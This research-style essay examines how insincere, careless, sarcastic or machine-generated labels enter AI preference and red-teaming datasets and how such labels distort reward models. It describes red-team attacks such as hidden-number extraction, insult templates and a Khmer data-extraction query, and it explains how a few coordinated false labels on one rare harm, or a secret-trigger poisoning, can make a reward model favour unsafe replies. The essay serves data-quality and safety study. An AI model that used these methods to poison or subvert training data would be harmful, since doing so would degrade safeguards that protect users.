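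In PluriHarms, the less consistent raters were also more lenient, so removing them would make the verdicts stricter. Nothing in the data shows that the stricter verdicts are right, and even a perfect measure of consistency would not show it. Removing these raters could also exclude the ambivalent people whom Zaller and Feldman describe and leave the decision to people who see only one side of a question.

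Consistency doesn't establish sincerity either. A joker who picks the rudest reply every time would pass a repeat test, so researchers need other statistical methods to tell jokers from sincere dissenters.

### Could it just be inattention?

A simpler explanation is that people weren't paying attention. A bored rater might score "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 without looking, and clearer tasks or stricter screening might remove most of the problem. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistencies persist among raters who pass attention checks and answer consistently on clear-cut items. They add that inconsistency varies with wording and type of content, which carelessness alone would not explain.

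They give no figures for the raters who passed the checks, so the first point is hard to assess. Passing a check also shows only that a rater was paying attention at that moment. The second point is weaker than it looks, because people are probably most careless with dull content such as greetings. The reactor prompts are better evidence, since random clicking would not make one wording seem so much less harmful than the other, but a rater who skimmed for alarming words could still produce that result.

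Other studies suggest that inattention is only part of the explanation. Abercrombie and colleagues recruited only people with perfect approval records, and each of them repeated their earlier labels 67% to 82% of the time. If a few careless raters had caused the inconsistency, the spread would have been wider. They accept, however, that inattention may account for some of it. In Wu's experiment, raters who did not notice a swap spent about as long on their explanations, and wrote about as much, as when they defended a choice they had really made.

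## How insincere answers enter preference data, and how common they are

Nobody knows what share of ratings is insincere, which makes the four views harder to judge. Published figures that might help range from under 1% to about half, but most of them don't measure preference ratings. The figures cover paid workers, volunteers, research panels, chatbot users and Reddit voters, who have different reasons for answering falsely and face different checks.

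### Paid crowdworkers and labeling firms

Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk earn a fee for each task, so they can earn more per hour by thinking less. To guard against this, researchers usually admit only workers whose earlier clients approved nearly all their work. *Creativity on Paid Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2020) required at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rate of 98%. Of the 170 recruits, nine gave a wrong answer when asked what planet we live on, 14 failed a check on whether they had read the instructions, and five had taken the survey twice. Among 153 recruits from Prolific, a platform built for academic studies, nobody got the planet wrong and one person failed the instructions check.

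Some workers failed both checks, so about 12% of those from Mechanical Turk failed at least one. The survey is small and six years old, and a wrong answer about the planet could come from someone joking, a script or someone who knows little English. Still, a nearly perfect approval record evidently doesn't guarantee that a worker is reading the questions.

Workers can now also ask a chatbot to do the task. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen answers they believed came from a language model. The share was 60% among researchers with more than five years' experience, perhaps because they had run more studies or were better at spotting such answers.

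The 44% is a share of researchers, and a researcher could say yes after seeing one bad answer in a thousand. Velutharambath and colleagues cite two earlier estimates of the share of workers. One put the share at 30% to 40% of crowdworkers, and in the other, 34% of Prolific participants admitted using a language model for open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

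Of the 44 researchers who had seen answers they believed were machine-written, 41 had expected them and 31 had taken precautions, mostly warnings and attention checks. Twenty-five excluded the answers they found. Six kept them in their data without marking them or treating them differently.

These figures are for written answers, and the rate for preference comparisons, which need only a click, could be well above or below 34%. Using a chatbot for a comparison saves the worker less typing, but it spares them the tedious part, which is reading two long replies. A worker who pastes both replies into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends also leaves no writing that could raise suspicion. The label might still be sensible, but it would record a model's preference when the developer had paid for a person's.

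Labeling firms sell similar work under contract, with more people between the rater and the developer. In the process Lambert describes, the main check is the developer's review of each batch. Workers who misunderstand long instructions can also produce unusable labels, so the share of work a developer discards doesn't measure spam. A firm's records of rejected work would help measure it only if the firm's reviewers had separated spam from honest mistakes.

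### Volunteers and the Trollboard

Volunteers aren't paid, but a project can give them other incentives. OpenAssistant, an open project to build a chatbot, awarded points for completed tasks and ranked its volunteers on daily, weekly, monthly and all-time leaderboards. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people took part. They wrote prompts, replied as the assistant, labeled one another's messages and ranked competing replies, and these rankings were the preference data.

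Many of the points OpenAssistant volunteers earned depended on how others reacted to their work. A reply earned more if others ranked it highly, and its writer could lose points if others marked it as spam. The spam label covered trolling as well as obvious junk, and the website automatically removed messages that several volunteers had marked as spam. Moderators could delete a single message or everything a user had written. They also had a page called the Trollboard, which ranked users by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. Volunteers built up a record on the site, unlike visitors to a public chatbot ranking, who can vote and leave.

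Volunteers could also rate a message's humor on a five-point scale, separately from its quality. This is a sensible way to handle jokes because someone who finds a useless reply funny can record that without ranking it as the best reply.

The best available estimate of trolling comes from a sample of 74,781 messages in five languages, of which volunteers or moderators had removed 3,422, or 4.6%. That rate is probably too high, because moderators also deleted messages for factual errors or bad grammar, and deleting a message also deleted every reply to it. An automatic detector gave the deleted messages an average obscenity score of about 2%, compared with 0.6% for the rest, so most of the deleted messages were apparently not abusive.

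The 4.6% is no use as a measure of false rankings, because a volunteer who wrote nothing and ranked the worst replies first would have given other users little to report. Kilcher and colleagues combined several people's rankings of the same replies, which limits the damage one person can do. They also warn that a small number of very active users supplied much of the data, and that some may have automated their contributions.

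### Recruited panels and PRISM

Researchers who recruit a panel know more about their raters, but they still rely partly on what people say about themselves. PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found the "Hello" rater, came from 1,500 people on Prolific, who earned £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*). The researchers drew samples in Britain and the United States to match the census on age, ethnicity and gender, and ran 33 smaller studies in other countries.

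Kirk and colleagues screened for people who were fluent in English. Some participants were born in, or lived in, countries for which there was no separate study. The researchers suggest that these people's Prolific profiles may have been out of date or incorrect, and kept the participants in. False claims made to get into a paid study would produce the same mismatch, though outdated profiles are probably more common.

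Participants also had to write their own text. The researchers appealed to their honesty, told them the research depended on it, and warned that anyone who used a language model would not be paid, but did not technically block the use of one. They then inspected 100 pieces of writing by hand and judged that people had written all of them. Finding no machine-written text in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, assuming the inspectors could recognize it. PRISM dates from late 2023, so workers' habits may also have changed before the later estimate of 34%.

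An automatic filter flagged 634 of PRISM's 106,554 texts, or 0.6%, for content such as harassment or violence. (The paper's main text gives 0.06%, apparently a misplaced decimal point.) The rate for participants' own prompts was 1.7%. Neither figure is a good measure of trolling, because the researchers had asked people to raise controversial subjects.

PRISM's design also gave people a reason to misreport their preferences. Each participant typed a prompt, saw replies from up to four models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The highest-rated model then continued the conversation. Someone who wanted to argue with an offensive model, or to see whether it would break its rules, could keep talking to it by rating it above the others. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* acknowledges that this may have happened and calls it preference falsification. These would be strategic answers,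 in the terms used earlier. Nobody knows how common they are, and requiring a good approval record would not prevent them.

Two other Prolific studies show how much the measured rate depends on screening. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) collected ratings from people with approval rates above 95%. The researchers removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or failing a later review, which left 1,095. For *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), researchers recruited 424 fact-checkers from a pool that Prolific had already selected for experience evaluating AI. They excluded four (0.9%) for failing an attention check.

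The study that lost a quarter of its recruits had the stricter approval requirement, 95% against 80%, so that filter can't explain the gap. The preselected pool probably explains part of it. But the first study's figure also includes people flagged for speed or in later review, and some people who finish quickly are just fast readers. A developer could report 1% or 25% "bad respondents" on the same platform without any change in how people behaved.

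### Live chatbot users

Ordinary users may talk to a chatbot because they are bored or want to make it say something embarrassing. Their messages become training data when a developer trains on logged conversations. The best-documented case is BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the public in 2022. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report that crowdworkers judged 31% of the human messages in its conversations to be poor, meaning off topic, nonsensical, incorrect, rude or otherwise unsuitable. The crowdworkers rated 42% of those poor messages, or about 13% of all human messages, as rude or inappropriate.

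Ju and colleagues concluded that real data may contain a significant number of trolls. That is a reasonable suspicion, but the 13% figure doesn't measure how many trolls there are, because one angry person can send many rude messages. The researchers' labeled test set contained 527 messages from only 81 conversations. Rude messages can also be accurate feedback, as when a user swears at a bot for talking nonsense.

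The users in that test set had not labeled anything, either. The crowdworkers judged whether each message was a good response in a conversation, not whether the user had given BlenderBot 3 a false rating. A user may be polite and press thumbs-up as a joke, or be rude and rate every reply honestly. The 31% is useful mainly as a warning to developers who plan to train on users' messages.

The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk and could also have been careless, so the researchers had three people judge each message, took the majority vote, and removed the work of anyone who misjudged a conversation with a known answer.

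### Upvotes and jokes

Reddit upvotes on jokes can become misleading preference labels even when nobody is insincere. A voter upvotes a joke because they enjoy it, and a researcher later records the vote as a judgment that the joke was more helpful than a serious answer.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP) is a widely used dataset of preferences inferred from Reddit votes. It contains 385,000 comparisons from 18 subreddits (Reddit's topic forums), on subjects from cooking to legal advice. According to Stanford's description, early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a later comment counts as preferred if it nevertheless has a higher score than an earlier one.

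The makers chose well-known subreddits where they expected people to value helpful answers. They excluded adult content, moderators' comments and edited posts, and required every comment to have a score of at least 2. They list no filter for humor. They took up to 50 comments from a post, so a joke posted last could win 49 comparisons if it finished with the highest score. Stanford suggests that developers limit the number of comparisons they use from each post, mainly to avoid overfitting. This would also limit the influence of a popular joke.

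Collecting more votes would not necessarily help. The first view assumes that voters' errors are independent, but Reddit shows each comment's score, and a high score attracts further upvotes.

In *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values*, Goyal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) come closest to measuring how often votes reward humor. They took 16,000 comments from 80 popular subreddits, each in the top 5% of its subreddit by score. Half of the comments were from 2016 and half from 2022. They asked the language model GPT-4o to name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's success. It named humor for 6,785 comments, or 42%. The share was 51% in 2016 and 34% in 2022.

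Those percentages are probably too high for SHP. The 80 subreddits include r/funny, where humor is expected, and two people who checked a sample of the qualities GPT-4o named rejected 23% of them. Counting humor only among successful comments also can't show how much it raised their scores, since many failed comments may have been attempts at jokes too.

Serious forums also reward humor. *ValueScope* (2024) compared three science subreddits and found that r/askscience, which supplies about 15,000 of SHP's comparisons, had the strongest preference for humorous comments, even though one of the other two is a parody of it. The researchers attribute this to strict moderation on r/askscience, which means that a funny comment that survives is usually a good answer as well. If so, some of the jokes in SHP deserve their votes.

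*The Language of Approval* (2025) found that toxic comments across 100 subreddits were less likely to reach the top quarter of scores. Voting therefore gives some protection against abuse, but much less against witty, unhelpful answers.

No study appears to have counted the jokes in SHP, although researchers still use it. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) uses it, for example. It would not be hard to sample a few thousand comparisons, ask people which answer is more helpful and which is funnier, and count how often the funnier but less helpful answer won.

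### Sarcastic thanks and polite failure

Developers can also infer a rating from what the user says next. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) told a language model to classify users' remarks, and suggested that positive feedback often includes words such as "good", "yes" and "okay", or moving on to the next step. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2024), Pang, Roller and colleagues tried simpler signals on conversations with BlenderBot. One version counted a bot's message as good if the user's next message was long. Another counted it as good if the next message was at least five words long and a classifier detected joy in it.

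Both methods can mistake irony for approval. "Oh good, you've deleted my essay" contains a positive word, and Pang and colleagues point out that a long reply may be a tirade against the bot. When they selected messages that were likely to get any reply, the share of controversial messages rose from 17% to 24.5%, possibly because provoked users answer back. Selecting for joyful replies reduced it to 8.5%.

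*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines feedback in two large collections of real chatbot conversations. Training on the content of the feedback, as well as whether it was positive or negative, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. The paper describes such feedback as a noisy signal, though sarcasm is only one possible source of the noise.

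The closest thing to a measurement of sarcasm is in Kongsilp's *Learning through Discernment* (2026). Kongsilp had a language model write 6,506 user reactions of nine kinds, then had the same model label them without being told the intended kinds. It labeled about half of the sarcastic reactions as approval, along with about half of those meant to be politely unhappy and 16% of those that warmly thanked the assistant for a failed attempt.

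Some of these errors may be due to unconvincing sarcasm, and real users may be easier or harder to read. The experiment also can't show how often people are sarcastic, which matters just as much. Suppose that of 100 reactions, 30 are sincere praise, 10 are polite complaints and two are sarcastic. If the model recognizes all the sincere praise and misreads half of each of the other two groups as praise, it will record 36 approvals, including five polite complaints and one sarcastic reaction. With these invented but plausible numbers, polite complaints cause five times as many false approvals as sarcasm.

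Kongsilp's other experiments show how serious that damage can be. A small shopping assistant practiced on simulated customers by day and trained each night on the attempts that a second model judged had pleased them. In one test, three of five copies almost stopped buying anything after the first night. Each had trained on one to three failed attempts in which the customer thanked it before giving up. An improved version of the second model, which first checked whether the customer had given a clear verdict, mistook 1% of polite complaints and give-ups for success, down from 15.8%, but it also missed more of the real approval.

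Customers can also be sincerely wrong. In a customer-service test, the simulated customers could not see whether the assistant had changed their booking or order. The reader interpreted their thanks correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted had failed, a problem that better irony detection would not fix.

No study seems to have measured how often real users' sarcasm or ironic thumbs-up ratings end up as praise in training data.

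### Why the figures can't be compared

| Source | What was counted | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical Turk | Recruits who failed at least one of two checks | About 12% |
| Researchers who use crowdworkers | Researchers who had noticed machine-written answers | 44% |
| OpenAssistant | Messages removed for any reason | 4.6% |
| Prolific, ordinary recruits | People removed for failed checks, speed or later review | About 25% |
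| Prolific, preselected AI evaluators | People removed for failed attention checks | 0.9% |
| PRISM | Texts flagged by an automatic content filter | 0.6% |
| BlenderBot 3 | Users' messages that crowdworkers judged poor | 31% |
| Reddit | Top-scoring comments that GPT-4o considered humorous | 42% |
| Inferred feedback | Model-written sarcasm that a model read as approval | About 50% |

The two figures in this table are barely comparable, so they don't show that live users are seven times worse than volunteers. OpenAssistant's moderators removed messages that broke the project's rules, while the crowdworkers who read BlenderBot 3's conversations judged whether each message was a good response. If those crowdworkers had judged OpenAssistant's messages by the same standard, the gap might have grown or disappeared.

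The share of insincere labels depends on how many ratings each insincere person submits, as well as how many insincere people there are. Suppose one rater in 100 is insincere and submits 50 ratings, while the other 99 submit five each. The insincere rater is 1% of the raters but supplies 50 of the 545 ratings, or about 9%. If that rater stops after one rating, the share is about 0.2%. Paid projects can cap or assign the work, but operators of volunteer projects and public chatbots have less control over who contributes most.

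None of the figures measures intent. The closest measure comes from the New Zealand survey about the raccoon army, in which 8.3% of respondents admitted to joking or answering insincerely. But they were answering questions about conspiracy theories, which people joke about more readily than a choice between two recipes.

### How to measure the rate

To find out how common insincere answers are in preference data, someone would have to go back to the raters. A developer could draw a random sample of comparisons before any filtering and show each one again to the person who judged it, within a day or so and with the two replies in the opposite order. The developer would pay the rater extra to consider the choice carefully. An independent researcher would then ask whether the original choice came from a real preference, a slip, a guess, a chatbot's advice, a protest or a joke. Raters would need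 a firm promise that they would not lose pay or future work for answering honestly.

The result would be the share of labels that raters say they did not mean. A changed answer alone would not count, since Abercrombie and colleagues found that even careful raters often contradict themselves. Sampling labels rather than people would weight raters by how many labels they gave. If the true rate is about 2%, roughly 3,000 independent labels would measure it to within half a percentage point. Measuring the rate for a rare subject, such as poisons, would take a separate sample of labels on that subject.

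Some people who lied the first time would lie again, so the developer should also plant pairs in which one reply is sensible and the other is gibberish. Honest raters should almost never choose the gibberish. People who click at random will choose it half the time, and people who deliberately reverse their answers will choose it every time. If raters choose the gibberish in 3% of planted pairs, then between 3% (if all the bad answers are reversed) and 6% (if all are random) of the answers to those pairs are insincere or careless. This check would miss a saboteur who lies about only one subject, and who would have no reason to confess in the interview.

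## Red-teaming data, where pretending is part of the task

Red-teamers pose as con artists or type bigoted questions as part of the task, so doing so is no sign of bad faith. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and three public events, points out that people in the field use "adversarial" for both malicious acts and ordinary stress-testing.

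Red-teamers can still mislead the developer who collects their work. They may mark the wrong reply as harmful, report that a failed attack succeeded, or submit the same trick a hundred times to be paid for each one.

### Anthropic's crowdworkers

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks that Anthropic collected from 324 American crowdworkers, nearly all from Mechanical Turk. Each worker wrote a short description of the planned attack, then chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it say something offensive or harmful. The worker saw two replies at every turn and picked the *more* harmful one, then rated the attack's success from 0 to 4 at the end. Anthropic let the workers decide what counted as "harmful".

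Mechanical Turk workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations. Some reused a template that asked for an insulting term, starting with a given letter, for a given group, and changed the letter and the group each time. Ganguli and colleagues blame payment by the task for this, but don't say how many attacks came from templates. About 50 workers produced roughly 80% of the attacks, so one worker reusing a template could produce a noticeable part of the dataset.

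The researchers found that very active or very skilled workers had not distorted the main results about how hard different models were to attack. This makes the comparison between models more credible, but it doesn't show that the attacks covered many kinds of harm. Anthropic's staff found successful types of attack that were missing from the workers' data, and no worker had tested the models' ability to write harmful code.

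*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Yuntao Bai and colleagues, describes the wider project, in which crowdworkers also judged replies to ordinary requests. About 20 people supplied 80% of the early data. The researchers read these people's conversations, kept working with those whose writing was varied and sophisticated, and banned a few who did very poor work. They expected people who wrote well to judge well too, and did not filter anyone by label quality.

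Anthropic's researchers later compared their own labels with the workers' on about 320 pairs and agreed only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The sample mixed both tasks, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the red-teaming labels alone. The low agreement does suggest that good writing is weak evidence of good labeling.

Workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. To check these ratings, Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers judge a sample of 1,000 attacks. Agreement among the attacker and the reviewers was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Reducing the ratings to yes or no raised this to 0.49, and leaving out the attacker raised it to 0.55. Attackers may have overrated their success a little, or they may have understood better than the reviewers what they had been trying to do. Anthropic paid them for completed conversations,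 so they had little financial reason to exaggerate.

Some false claims of success were probably sincere. Workers asked the model for dangerous technical instructions, and the researchers doubted that every worker could tell a working answer from nonsense that sounded confident.

The measure of success also affected the findings. Larger models were no harder to attack than smaller ones according to the workers' own ratings, but according to the reward model's scores, models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they got larger. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that Anthropic had trained those models to score well on the same reward model, so its scores were not an independent check.

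### Turning the label around

A reward model should score the less harmful reply higher, so a developer has to reverse each red-teamer's choice before training, as Anthropic did. A reader could easily miss this because *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes workers in the same project as labeling the response "more helpful or harmless".

Suppose a red-teamer asks for a cruel message to a colleague who has just lost their job. Reply A is the cruel message. Reply B declines and offers to help write something kind. Ninety percent of workers correctly pick A as the more harmful reply. After the reversal, B has won 90% of the comparisons, and its score should be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20 points, above A's. If the developer forgets the reversal, A ends up 2.20 points ahead, and training rewards the chatbot for writing cruel messages.

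The usual accuracy test might not catch the mistake, because developers normally test a reward model on comparisons set aside from the same dataset, and those would be backwards too. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness did much worse than chance on harmlessness, and vice versa, because avoiding harm often means refusing to help. Unreversed red-teaming labels would remove some of this conflict by teaching the model that complying is nearly always better, so accuracy could even rise.

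Bai and colleagues' main dataset had about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 from red-teaming. Forgetting to reverse the red-teaming labels would leave about 31% of all labels backwards, which is below the one-half limit that people who hold the first view rely on. But all the backwards labels would be for attempts to get something harmful. Anyone who reads 20 of these comparisons should notice the mistake.

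A single worker who misreads the instruction is harder to spot. The red-teaming screen looked much like the helpfulness one, where workers picked the better reply, and Anthropic often invited red-teamers to switch to that task if the content upset them. If 10% of the labels on the cruel message come from workers who misread the instruction, B still wins 82% of the comparisons, with a lead of 1.52 points. But if one prolific worker supplies 60% of the labels on a subject and misreads the instruction throughout, B wins only 42%, and the reward model learns the wrong preference on that subject.

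The reversal also changes which raters damage the data. A joker who always picks the most appalling reply would spoil an ordinary preference dataset, but in red-teaming that is the correct choice. A saboteur who wants a harmful chatbot has to mark the *safer* reply as more harmful, which leaves the same record as misreading the instruction. Outsiders can't look for either kind of rater in the attack data Anthropic released, because although it gives each worker an anonymous number, the fields it lists don't include the rejected replies.

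Each conversation continued from the reply the worker chose, so Anthropic had workers choose the worse one to push the assistant as far as it would go. A worker might therefore have picked a milder reply that left a better opening for the next message. Bai and colleagues also came to think that conversations that kept getting worse were a poor way to teach good behavior. They recommend that anyone training harmless models have workers mostly choose the better reply, which would also make the reversal unnecessary.

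### Why people do it

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who had been attacking language models in December 2022 and January 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. They included security professionals, academics, an artist and an inventory worker at a cannabis farm. Most did it in their own time, out of curiosity or because they enjoyed it. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Some played games such as getting a model to explain how to raise the dead.

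Many also worried about what the models might do if nobody tested them in public, and some hoped that the work would get them a job. Others mentioned attention online. One person had asked ChatGPT to rewrite the rap song "Baby Got Back" in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*, and about 100,000 people saw the result. An audience like that may lead people to look for funny failures rather than dull but serious ones.

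None of the 28 participants said they wanted to do harm. But Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people would be unlikely to admit to anything illegal, and they define red-teaming as non-malicious. They also recruited people who shared their methods openly, then asked them to suggest others, so they were unlikely to reach a secretive saboteur.

The study is still good evidence that playfulness and useful work go together. A red-teamer who laughs at a chatbot's terrible reply may have found a real fault and labeled it correctly, whereas someone who answers a school survey for a laugh is giving false information. Anthropic's paid workers said they enjoyed the task too.

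### Points for easy finds

At the DEF CON hacker convention in August 2023, 2,244 people tried to make chatbots from eight developers misbehave. The 21 challenges ranged from getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number to getting it to do arithmetic wrongly. According to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*, contestants had 50 minutes each and chose which challenges to attempt. Judges awarded points for the submissions they accepted, and the top three contestants each won a graphics card worth $4,500.

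This scoring probably favored easy finds. Michigan Public (2023) reported that a false claim about a historical political figure or event earned 20 points. The organizers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, list 510 points for the winner from 21 accepted submissions, 440 for the runner-up from 19, and 360 for third place from 18. That is 20 to 24 points per submission, so the leaders seem to have won by submitting many finds of ordinary value. ITPro Today reported that it was hard to trick the chatbots into breaking their rules but easy to get them to state falsehoods, so a contestant with 50 minutes had good reason to collect falsehoods.

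The slides also give the number of conversations on each challenge. Contestants had 2,350 on the credit card challenge, the most of any, 1,668 on bad arithmetic, and only 191 on "overcorrection", which required showing that a model treated a minority group and a majority group inconsistently. A hard challenge can attract many conversations because people keep failing. The counts show where contestants spent their time, and a developer would be misled by reading them as a list of the models' worst faults.

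Contestants submitted a conversation when they believed they had succeeded. Judges accepted 2,702 of 6,384 submissions, or 42%. The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals. Some of the rejected submissions may have been bluffs, but hopeful contestants and strict judges could also explain the acceptance rate.

Other organizers have changed the incentives. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) was a contest to make image generators produce unsafe pictures from innocent-looking prompts. Five people checked each entry, and the contestant earned 0.2 points for each checker who agreed that the prompt was safe and the picture was unsafe. The organizers then multiplied the total by a score for variety, so a hundred versions of one trick earned less than a hundred different tricks.

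CSET (2024), a Georgetown University research center, describes DEF CON's 2024 event, which asked for written reports of flaws in a single model. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 participants submitted 200 reports and received $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. They averaged 0.4 reports per person, compared with 2.8 submissions per person the year before, probably because each report took more work. Quantity was still a goal at a Singapore event that November, where trainers explained the points system so that teams could produce as many results as possible (University of Tokyo, 2024).

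### What newer contests measure

Recent contests show how much a red-teamer's success depends on the target. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, analyzed a ten-day public contest with 217 active players. About 98% of them solved the introductory challenge and 34% solved the last. In a month-long contest run by the UK's AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan, participants made 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000, or 3.4%, succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). Nearly all attempts in such a contest fail, so a failed attack is not evidence that the attacker was lazy.

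Paid red-teamers show the same pattern. For *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 American remote workers attacked OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini and a version trained to resist such attacks. Each worker received ten combinations of task and system, usually with a $510 bounty on each. They succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained version, or 7.1% when a monitor also checked its output. They tried harder against the stronger systems, making more attempts per task, but succeeded less often.

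An attack that succeeds easily can still be important. Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA (2026), compared attempts to extract protected information from an AI system in two languages. It took 1.09 hours and 58 techniques in English, while a single simple question worked at once in Khmer. The Khmer attack exposed a weakness that any Khmer speaker could stumble on, although it looks careless when judged by time and effort.

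Researchers still don't agree on what counts as a successful attack. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that researchers often took their criteria from earlier datasets or judging programs without stating them. When it applied eight evaluation methods to identical replies, the choice of method and cut-off changed the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked safer. The test covered only two models and two kinds of attack, and one person supplied the human labels, but it shows that a rejected claim of success may still be honest.

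*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), based on interviews with people who build these datasets, adds that researchers who reuse a dataset often inherit its makers' idea of harm. One team that collected examples of social stigma kept only those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. A team with such a standard could reject a real harm reported by a red-teamer from another country.

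### Which survey checks carry over

A test of whether workers understood the instructions also works well for red-teaming data. As in the test with gibberish replies, the developer can plant pairs, this time with one plainly dangerous reply and one polite refusal, and ask which is more harmful. A worker who gets nearly all of them wrong has probably misread the question, and the developer should talk to them before deciding whether to reverse or discard their labels.

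Independent review of claimed successes also helps if the reviewers have a written standard and the expertise to apply it. Searching for near-identical prompts is useful too, and would have found the insult template. But a careful red-teamer may also write such prompts, changing one word at a time to learn what makes an attack work, so limiting the pay or the training weight for repeated prompts is safer than banning the person who wrote them.

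Checks on what people type would seriously damage red-teaming data. A filter for offensive language would remove many of the successful attacks, and a ranking by complaints, like OpenAssistant's Trollboard, would probably put the best red-teamers near the top. A claim to hold a nuclear submarine license is a warning sign in a survey, but a red-teamer who makes that claim to a chatbot may be doing what the developer asked. But strange prompts don't prove good faith, since trolls can also choose difficult inputs.

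Ranking workers by speed, success rate or agreement with the majority is nearly as risky. A speed cutoff could remove whoever found the weakness in Khmer, and a minimum success rate would penalize people assigned to the safest models. Agreement is a poor test because it was low even among Anthropic's reviewers. Asking people whether they were joking, as the New Zealand researchers did, would flag many of Inie and colleagues' interviewees. A developer would learn more by asking workers whether they meant the labels they gave.

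## Do insincere labels cancel out in a reward model?

False labels scattered across a dataset mostly cancel out, but if they are concentrated on one subject, they can reverse what a reward model learns about it. A developer who knows only that 1% of all labels are false can't tell whether the damage is trivial or serious. They also need to know the share of false labels on each kind of prompt.

### One rare harm among 10,000 comparisons

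Suppose a developer has 10,000 comparisons, and 100 of them concern a rare kind of harmful request, such as one for help making a poison. Each of the 100 offers a safe reply and an unsafe one, and sincere raters choose the safe reply in 90. The safe reply's reward advantage is then ln(90/10), or +2.20.

Now suppose people drawn to the subject, because they find it funny or want a dangerous chatbot, add 120 labels, always choosing the unsafe reply. Their labels make up 1.2% of the data but 55% of the labels on this harm. The safe reply now wins only 90 of 220 comparisons, and its advantage falls to ln(90/130), or −0.37, so the reward model scores the unsafe reply higher.

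If the 120 labels were random and spread over every subject, only one or two would concern the harm, and the advantage would barely move. The table also shows the two cases in between:

| How the 120 raters choose | Labels spread over all subjects | Labels all on the rare harm |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +2.15 | +0.76 |
| Always the unsafe or worse reply | +2.08 | −0.37 |

Respondents who choose at random and cluster on one subject weaken the reward model's correct preference there but don't reverse it. Respondents who always pick the worse reply do little harm if their labels are spread across many subjects. The preference reverses only when the false labels are on the same subject and agree with one another.

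With ten times as many sincere comparisons and the same 120 false ones, the safe reply wins 900 to 220, and its advantage is +1.41. If the false labels also increase tenfold, the advantage returns to −0.37.

The reversal would barely change the model's score on an ordinary accuracy test. On a test set of sincere comparisons with the same mix of subjects, the model's accuracy on the rare harm would fall from 90% to 10%. Overall accuracy would fall by only 0.8 percentage points, because the harm accounts for 1% of the test.

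The calculation treats the harm as if the developer scored it separately. In practice, sincere labels about other dangers might lead a real reward model to favour the safe reply again. That would not always be enough, because Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward model was inaccurate on prompts with the secret word but still accurate on the rest.

### Shared errors and one-sided errors

Errors can also fail to cancel because raters share them. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* borrows a formula from survey statistics to show how much this matters. If *N* raters work in groups of *n*, and *ρ* measures how similar the answers within a group are, from 0 to 1, then

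effective number of raters = *N* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

With 1,000 raters in five groups of 200 and a *ρ* of 0.1, the divisor is 20.9, so the raters are about as informative as 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured *ρ* among people who rate chatbots. A joke that spread through one vendor's staff could have the same effect as the shared working conditions the paper discusses.

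Errors shared within a group of raters may still cancel between groups. If one vendor's raters favor silly replies and another's favor serious ones, these errors may be more likely to cancel in data from fifty vendors than in data from five.

Hiring more independent raters doesn't make one-sided errors cancel out. Suppose 20% of labels come from raters who are 15 percentage points more likely than they should be to choose a certain kind of reply. The average then moves by 0.20 × 15, or 3 points, and an even split becomes 53 to 47. The paper is about strained and distressed raters, but the same arithmetic applies to expressive raters who vote against gushing replies to annoy the company.

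When labels split 53 to 47 between two responses, the favored response gets a reward advantage of only 0.12. Even an advantage this small can matter, because the developer then trains the language model to maximize the reward.

### How training can enlarge an error

Developers usually train the language model to earn a high reward minus a penalty for moving too far from its original behavior. In the ideal case, training multiplies the odds of one reply over another by

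exp(reward advantage / *β*)

where *β* is the weight of the penalty. A small *β* lets the model chase the reward harder. With a *β* of 0.1, an advantage of 0.12 multiplies the odds by 3.3, so a model that used to give two replies equally often now gives the favored one 77% of the time. Raters who were divided 53 to 47 have produced a model that is divided 77 to 23.

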